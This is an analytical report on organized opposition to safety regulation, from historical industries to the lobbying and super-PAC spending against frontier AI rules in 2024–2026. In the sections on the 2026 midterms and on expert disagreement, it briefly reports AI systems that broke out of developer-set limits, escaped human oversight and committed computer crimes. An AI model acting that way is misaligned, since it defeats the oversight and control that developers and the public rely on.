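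Truth-table analysis gives the same answer. Mello explains that if two combinations lead to the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition is redundant in those circumstances. If the drug makers' cost counts as heavy, they differ from the CFC makers of 1980 only in whether the harm was disputed. Both groups fought, so the dispute was redundant. Comparing the drug makers with the cryptocurrency firms shows in the same way that a public following was redundant.

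Whether the harm was in dispute did affect what opponents said. Cigarette makers argued for decades that harm was unproven, and in 1977 the biologists told Congress that no danger had come to light. Groups without a scientific dispute found other arguments. Food companies warned about grocery prices, crypto firms said the law did not fit their product, and space companies said it was too early to know what rules to write. Uncertainty about harm gives a coalition a convenient argument, but it does not seem to be why coalitions form.

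Half of the fights also lacked a public following. Such a following may matter more for winning than for organizing. Vapers and patients with incurable diseases could reach politicians in a way that a trade association could not.

### Other explanations

Wealth does not explain which groups fight. The chemical industry could have afforded a campaign against the weapons treaty but did not mount one, and DuPont was not short of money in 1986. The biologists campaigned with very little, relying on scientific societies, letters and personal contacts. Money does explain how large a campaign becomes and how long it survives. Fairshake could spend millions of dollars on a single Senate race, while the Gordon Conference letters cost almost nothing.

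National politics could also explain some of the pattern. Opponents can stop a rule at many points under American law, and American courts and elections attract private money. British ministers instead brought scientists and trade unions into an advisory group, and the recombinant DNA safety rules met little resistance. However, seven of the eight quiet cases in the table concern American groups or American law, so the American system does not always produce a fight. National politics may also work by changing the conditions themselves. Consultation in Britain made the rules easier to live with, which would have left biologists less to fight about. Only two cases in the table are set wholly outside the United States, too few to separate these possibilities.

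Ideology is a more serious challenge to the finding about cost. Conservative politicians and think tanks organized against the chemical weapons treaty although it cost them nothing, and anti-abortion groups organized against a cloning bill for moral reasons. The finding therefore applies only to people whom a rule binds. Others can oppose a rule on principle and ally with an industry that wants their help. But ideology does not predict well which industries will fight. The chemical makers ignored the conservatives who wanted to save them from regulation, and the biologists of 1977 had liberal supporters.

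Skilled organizers probably explain the timing and style of a campaign better than they explain whether an industry has a reason to mount one. John Hill designed the tobacco industry's strategy, and Harlyn Halvorson brought the scientific societies together. Without them the campaigns might have started later or been less effective. But industries can hire skilled organizers, and the same organizers don't always start a fight. Burson-Marsteller helped Philip Morris build a national smokers' group in 1993, and four years later it advised Europe's biotechnology companies to keep out of arguments about risk. Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known lobbyist in cryptocurrency and still could not unite the industry behind one bill.

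### The limits of the comparison

Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, objected that researchers who compare a few cases must assume that causes always produce their effects, that everything has been measured correctly, that each outcome has one cause, and that causes do not interact. A truth table avoids the last two assumptions because it allows for combinations of causes and several routes to the same result. It offers less protection against measurement errors. If Kennedy's bill would have placed little burden on biologists, as Britain's experience suggests, changing that one entry to "no" would leave a heavy burden in seven of the eight fights, or 88 per cent, which is below the threshold for a condition that is almost always necessary.

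Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, recommends comparing probabilities instead of looking for rules without exceptions. Opponents organized in eight of the eleven clear cases where the cost was heavy or disputed, and in none of the five where it was light. This supports a modest claim, which one new counterexample would weaken but not refute.

The cases are also famous. Lawsuits made the cigarette companies' files public, and campaigners had good reason to publicize the ban on blinding lasers. Thousands of ordinary safety rules that no historian studies pass each year. Half of the clear cases here are fights, but the proportion among all rules must be far lower. The sample may also miss some industry victories, because there is no case to study when an industry is strong enough that no legislator proposes a rule.

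Knowing the outcome can also influence the entries. Because DuPont gave up its fight, a reader can easily conclude that the fight was unwinnable in 1986. The entry is "disputed" because the main evidence is what two participants said they had believed, and the treaty was still about a year away. The remedy is to have several people, ideally unaware of the outcome, fill in the table from documents written before it, and to check how often they agree.

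The cases are not fully independent either. Food companies sought a bargain in 2016 much like the one cigarette makers had won in 1965, and the same public relations firm worked in both industries. Opponents learn from one another, so the eighteen cases provide less evidence than eighteen independent ones would.

The hardest problem is that opponents create some of the conditions. Cigarette companies paid for scientific doubt and for smokers' groups, and cryptocurrency firms helped elect their allies. This is a reason to trust the columns about cost more than those about allies, following and harm, because a rule's text and an industry's structure usually exist before the campaign. But opponents can influence cost too. Cigarette makers agreed early on not to compete on safety, which helped keep the cost of any safety rule shared across the industry.

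## How did organized opposition to frontier AI rules form, and what has it won?

Frontier AI companies, like the aircraft makers of the 1920s, began by asking for rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. By early 2026 OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to a campaign against legislators who wrote AI rules. Venture capital investors built much of the opposition in between. Many had disliked licensing from the start, and in 2024 they organized against a California bill.

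### Asking for rules while softening them

The European Union was finishing its AI Act when Altman testified. The Act reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and some legislators wanted to put general-purpose models in that class. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had argued against this in a paper it sent to European officials the year before. Parliament's version did not class general-purpose models as high-risk. Altman also said OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply, but he retracted the remark within days.

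Altman's two positions were less contradictory than they look, because the licence he described to the Senate would have applied to models above some future level of capability, while the European proposal would have covered products OpenAI was already selling.

Smaller European companies such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany went further, arguing that strict duties would leave the market to American companies. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. The companies won lighter duties in the compromise that December, but the duties remained binding. Every maker of a general-purpose model must publish some information about its training, and only the makers of the largest ones must test for serious dangers and report accidents.

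Some technologists already suspected the large companies' motives. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and investor, accused them of encouraging fears of human extinction to get rules that would burden open-source competitors, who publish their models for anyone to use. That December Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced the firm would support politicians who favoured new technology and oppose those who wanted to hold it back.

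### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents, protect employees who raised concerns, and be able to shut down the copies of the model they controlled. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack. California's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

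The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," Wiener said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

### Who joined against it

Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator led the opposition. Meta, Google, OpenAI and trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce wrote letters against the bill. Open-source developers and some academics joined for their own reasons. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, called it well-intentioned but ill informed.

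Open-source developers feared being held responsible for what strangers did with their models. A company such as Meta can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, once it has published them. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from sharing models that universities and small firms depend on. Critics pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up, although many academics without such ties shared the concern. Wiener had already limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. He later made anyone who spent $10 million or more adapting a published model responsible for the new version.

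Start-up investors warned that the bill would crush young companies. This was the weakest objection, because the bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and few start-ups could spend that much on one model. Computing was also getting cheaper. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the law would have covered fewer models over time unless officials adjusted the thresholds. Investors had a better case about indirect effects, since many start-ups build on models that larger firms give away.

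OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that a California law could drive engineers out of the state. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision of the bill, and that moving would not help because the law covered any company that did business in California. He agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one, and so far it has not.

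Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 after disagreements about safety, took a middle position. In July it asked lawmakers to let the state punish companies only after harm had occurred or was imminent, and to drop a proposed new regulator. Wiener made large changes to the bill on 15 August. According to Bustamante, he took the industry's advice and removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, which opponents had said could send engineers to prison. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Meta and the investors still opposed it.

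### Why Newsom vetoed it

The opponents had little success with legislators. Bustamante records that the bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly 48 to 16 in August, and that the Senate then approved the amended text 30 to 9. But Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

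In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and accepted that a state law might be justified.

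Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 only partly match the opponents' aims. He objected partly because the bill depended on model size alone, but the remedy would be a law that covers more models, which start-up investors would have liked even less. An early version covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as the largest ones, but legislators dropped that clause during the summer under pressure from critics.

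The veto was still the opponents' first large victory. SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) describes Newsom as siding with most of Silicon Valley and several leading Democrats. The state's chamber of commerce thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber 2024). Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the governor had thrown away the country's best chance of putting guardrails on AI. Nobody outside his office can say how much the lobbying mattered, but Newsom needed to hear from only a few people he trusted, including Pelosi.

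### The moratorium on state laws

Defeating one state's bill did not help opponents much if the other 49 states could write their own. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that states were considering hundreds of AI bills, and asked the federal government to pre-empt them for companies that cooperated with it voluntarily. In May the House passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Congress offered no federal safety standard to replace those laws.

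Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote the Senate's version, which tied the ban on state AI laws to federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was far too long when the technology was changing so fast. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against copying musicians' voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

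The ban had more support than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it, because by then it was certain to fail and nobody gained by defending it. But the opponents of state rules had lost even though they put pre-emption in a bill that Congress was bound to pass and the president's party controlled both chambers. A second attempt, to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill, failed that autumn.

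On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered most burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia campaigned against AI money and won his race for the state Senate in June 2026.

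### The narrower laws that passed

On the day of the veto, Newsom said leading researchers would help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li, who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group, which recommended requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around that advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

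SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require audits or a shutdown capability, or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead, and Meta called the law a positive step after it passed. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations still objected that states should not regulate AI. Most of the large developers had already published safety frameworks, so the law required few changes from them.

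Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former software engineer, and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it for months. She signed it in December, a week after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amendments cut the largest fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and asked for a federal law.

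The opponents could count this as a partial success. The two states had the most ambitious bills in the country, but both ended up with laws about disclosure rather than about what a company may release. Supporters can still amend those laws later, which is why pre-emption remained the opponents' main demand.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, launched in August 2025, about eight weeks after the Senate vote, with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. That year, Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

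Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method, and Fortune (2025) reported that the two committees shared a strategist, Josh Vlasto. Leading the Future supports Democrats through one affiliate, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. Its ads seldom discussed AI, just as Fairshake's seldom discussed cryptocurrency. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a $372,000 advertising campaign that praised Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate, as a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI. Gober won his primary.

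Leading the Future wants one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, summarizes the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. The group says it supports some regulation, including protections for children, but the moratorium its allies supported in 2025 contained no national rules.

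Public First, its rival, began a few months later under two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It wants stricter safeguards and opposes pre-emption without a strong federal standard. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's associated nonprofit, Public First Action. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the gift on elections. The gift can still help campaigning, because paying for the group's other work can free other donors' money for elections.

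Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, blames Anthropic for the contest. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future might never have existed without Anthropic's efforts to pass state laws. His group has opposed such laws, so his account is partisan, but it is plausible because Wiener's and Bores's bills were advancing with help from an important company in the industry. The moratorium's failure probably mattered as much, because it showed investors that lobbying alone would not get them pre-emption.

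### How much money was there?

Estimates of how much Leading the Future has raised differ because they count different things. The group said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Michigan Public, citing the research group OpenSecrets, put the super PAC's total at a little over $75 million in June. The larger number includes affiliates that may not have to file with the Federal Election Commission. It may also include pledges, which donors do not always keep. The Brockmans promised $50 million but gave only half, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (2026).

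Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides, including money to nonprofits. It lists OpenAI among the developers behind this spending. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has never donated to a super PAC or a candidate. Both can be accurate because Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave as an individual, though few voters are likely to distinguish his donations from the company's.

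Some of the money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A campaign finance watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. The sources agree that it spent a little over $8 million against him but disagree about spending on the other side. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, while Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the committees that favour regulation. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the race covers only the two main networks. The best-supported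 total for all spenders is about $27 million. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, puts the year's three most expensive contests at $105.6 million together, and subtracting the other two, in Ohio and Nebraska, leaves roughly that amount.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, so Leading the Future's advertisements probably did not decide the race. The group did not celebrate the result. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", and he later endorsed aggressive federal regulation.

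Leading the Future had kept one supporter of regulation out of Congress, but another took the seat. Kovacevich thought the spending was aimed less at Manhattan's voters than at other politicians, to warn them that writing AI rules without the industry could bring an expensive attack. The warning was less clear because those politicians could also see that $19 million had come in to defend Bores. Bores said afterwards that the attacks had helped draw attention to AI.

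### The retreat before November

By April 2026, the AI industry's political committees had won nearly every race they spent money on, mostly by backing strong candidates, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026). After June they grew cautious. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). A week before the vote, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

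Public opinion was turning against AI. People objected to data centres, which use a great deal of power and water, and feared for their jobs. An NBC News poll in March found that 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Over the summer, several AI systems broke out of the limits their developers had set. Opponents of the industry's money also organized, and QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists more than 50 groups that asked candidates to refuse help from Leading the Future.

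Its donors began to leave as well. OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations in internal messages that Semafor obtained (Lovely 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*). At the end of September, Brockman told them he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Brockman and five other technology executives had also signed a safety accord with Trump that promised independent audits. The Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網 reported that the donation cast doubt on that promise (*OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*). A spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted contributing.

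Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Some of its late spending seemed to conflict with its purpose, including $200,000 in support of Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin, whose publication favours regulation, conclude that the group had committed itself to positions that voters would no longer accept, such as overriding state laws without a federal standard to replace them.

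In early October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated this as an admission of failure. But Altman's company had not paid for any of the campaigns and by then had good reason to distance itself from them, so his remark is better evidence of embarrassment than of how well the advertisements worked.

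### The results

White's final count is $79 million of AI money across 68 House and Senate seats, of which $50.2 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. The Intercept's two figures add up to about $59 million because they leave out smaller committees and the last days of the campaign. The apparent lean towards Democrats comes largely from the Manhattan primary. All the main candidates there were Democrats, so money spent for or against Bores probably counts as helping a Democrat. Without that race, the two parties' shares would be fairly close.

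The table lists races in which the AI committees spent noticeable sums. The amounts, except those for the Manhattan primary, come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | About $8 million against Alex Bores, about $19 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
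| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary, from Public First | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First, and $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) from another group that supports regulation | Rutinel won |
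| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) from Leading the Future, $612,000 against her from the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Buckhout lost |

The industry spent more on South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race. Stan puts the total at $4.8 million, counting two committees linked to Leading the Future. White's lower figure, published a day earlier, may have missed the latest filings. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent as "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. Those votes were mostly about land, electricity and water, so they are weak evidence of what voters think of safety testing. But they gave candidates an easy way to use AI companies' support against an opponent.

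*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that this anger helped Democrats win Congress. Its effect is difficult to separate from the general swing to the party, which would have defeated many Republicans regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Earlier in the year, a Blue Rose Research survey ranked AI only 29th out of 39 issues by importance to voters. Public First also spent money on Republicans who lost, in Alabama for example, so the results partly reflected a bad year for Republicans rather than voters' judgment of one side in the AI dispute.

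Leading the Future could still benefit from its money. It finished with more than $20 million unspent and had helped elect members in safe seats. Sledge observed that a few friends in Congress can be enough to stop a law, even if they could never pass one.

### Anthropic's call for binding rules

Frontier AI companies now disagree openly about regulation, but they no longer divide simply into OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In November Amodei proposed a law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.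 Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge repeats Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. It deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic already employs many safety researchers, so audits and tests would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. A waiting period could also protect a leading company from being overtaken. But it would delay the leader too, and rules that apply only to the strongest models would not affect most start-ups.

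In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft looks more like the hedging that Meckling found in climate policy than an attempt to shut out competitors, which would probably have involved expensive licences. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Amodei's November proposal was considerably stricter, which may reflect the backlash, a change of mind, or the difference between an essay and a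 bill.

Members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None includes the provision Leading the Future wanted most, which would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the government the power to block models, but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, similar to the licensing Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties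 without being instructed to. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of the three is law, and any bill that has not passed will expire with the current Congress, as the Clarity Act will. The opponents have therefore prevented binding federal safety legislation for more than three years after Altman's testimony, but they have not stopped the states. In 2027 they will face a Democratic Congress and have fewer willing donors than in 2025.

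## Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI, and what follows for oversight?

Most of the seven conditions hold for frontier AI, but this depends on the rule. California and New York require the largest developers to disclose how they manage safety. The three bills before Congress would go much further and let the government block a model. The table scores both kinds of rule on the same signs used for the historical cases.

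| Condition | Disclosure and audit rules | Rules that can block or slow a model |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy cost | No | Yes |
| Few bearers | Yes | Yes |
| Shared cost | No | Disputed |
| Winnable fight | Yes | Yes |
| Public following | Disputed | Disputed |
| Political allies | Yes | Disputed |
| Disputed harm | Yes | Yes |

### The cost and who would bear it

Disclosure rules cost large developers little. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required published safety frameworks and outside audits. It covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to ArcaMax. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, gives the penalty as $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a covered firm's yearly revenue.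 Audits would cost more, but the companies will soon be paying for them anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

A rule that can stop a release threatens a developer's main business. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three bills, would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers compete mainly on how good their newest model is, so a forced delay could lose them customers.

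Few companies would have to comply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five.

Those few developers disagree about regulation. In September 2026 OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu 2026), while Anthropic was circulating its own bill. Both already do much of what a disclosure law would demand, so such a law would burden some developers more than others. A limit on the pace of development would come closer to hurting all of them, because each would have to hold back its best model. Amodei has asked for such a limit anyway. But as DuPont's stance on CFCs showed, a company's support for a mild rule is weak evidence that it would accept a strict one.

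With costs divided this way, the comparison correctly predicts that developers would not form a united front. It does not predict Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed state AI laws. In the historical cases, no clear fight formed while a leading member of the group stood to gain from the rule. The closest precedent is the 2009 tobacco law, which R.J. Reynolds fought and Philip Morris supported. The super PAC's main backers, however, were people the rules would not have bound, such as venture capital investors and OpenAI's president. The finding about cost therefore does not account for rich investors, who can organize opposition even when the leading firms won't.

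### Votes, allies and public opinion

A federal law looked possible but far from certain in late 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, including one that would have required audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the industry's warnings. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the odds of a law, but the president can still veto a bill. A campaign is worth most to its backers when the odds are in this middle range, so opponents have good reason to keep spending.

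Open-source developers gave the opponents of California's 2024 bill a genuine public following, though a small one. The wider public leans the other way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. In a 2025 survey, 72 per cent of American adults had concerns about AI, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). A poll published in December 2026 found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. These surveys asked different questions, so they can't show a trend, and a person can have concerns without wanting any particular law.

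Many more people use chatbots than ever vaped, but nobody has organized them against safety rules. Vapers stood to lose a product they were already buying, while a rule on new models would mostly make chatbot users wait longer for something they have not yet tried.

The companies could still try to build a following. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that they may use their own systems to sway opinion, and mentions an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. Supporters of regulation have organized too. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by the government, not the companies.

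The opponents' political allies are less reliable than they were in 2025, when the White House was trying to strike down state AI laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyber operations. Senior officials who had dismissed the security risks began to take them seriously afterward. Hashim and colleagues say that the licensing in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The president's adviser David Sacks still attacks proposals like Amodei's, so opponents of such rules have an ally in the White House even as it acts as a regulator.

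Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. In RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) noted that accounts of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of accounts of nuclear war. By September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation could point to models that had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. Those incidents showed that developers can lose control of an AI system, but not how likely a catastrophe is, which is the main question in a debate over licensing.

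### Does organized business usually win?

Money is a poor predictor of who wins in Washington. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed a random sample of 98 federal policy issues from around 2000 for four years each. Policy did not change in about 60 per cent of them. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns, partly because rich groups often faced other rich groups. Defending the existing policy was a bigger advantage than having more money. When policy did change, though, the change was usually large.

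Allies in government mattered more than campaign money. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) report in *Partners in Advocacy* that the side with more senior officials on it won 78 per cent of the time, while the side with more campaign money from PACs won 50 per cent of the time. The first figure probably overstates how much officials help, because Mahoney and Baumgartner also found that officials prefer to lead campaigns that already look strong.

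Using the same 98 issues, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) found in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* that business was less likely than citizen groups to reach its goals when it faced opposition, but much more likely to succeed than other groups when neither faced any. In a Penn State article, Hojnacki gave funding for an Army helicopter as an example of an issue that interests nobody else.

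Two other political scientists explain why public attention matters. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith used the positions of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to identify issues on which business was united. These tended to be ideological disputes that the public followed, and they were largely decided by elections and public opinion. Business was therefore most united where it had least control over the result. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters cared and politicians deferred to managers' expertise.

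Other evidence is less reassuring. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that policy tends to follow the positions of the most powerful interest groups. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that both results can be true, because a few entrenched groups can have influence even though total spending on each side of an issue cancels out. The 98 issues also predate super PACs, and Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have since revisited them to see whether business has gained an advantage.

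Existing policy is hard to change, which both helps and hurts opponents of AI safety rules. When they oppose a federal safety law, they want Congress to do nothing, which is the most common result. But they need Congress to act when they ask it to override state laws, and in 2025 they failed to get that change. AI also stopped being a quiet issue in 2026, when candidates began to attack one another over the industry's money.

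If Congress passes a law, officials will still have to make some of the most important decisions, including what counts as an adequate audit, who may carry it out and when a threshold should change. The companies' lawyers will follow those decisions more closely than most voters will. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has already objected that the audits in the June draft could expose trade secrets, the same argument that drug companies made against biological inspections.

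### Binding only a few firms

Legislators could write a rule that binds only the largest developers, so that universities and start-ups have no reason to join the opposition. The cloning debate supports this approach, because scientists and patients accepted a ban on cloning for birth but fought one that also covered research. A narrow rule could also simplify oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, with about five developers, a government testing team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

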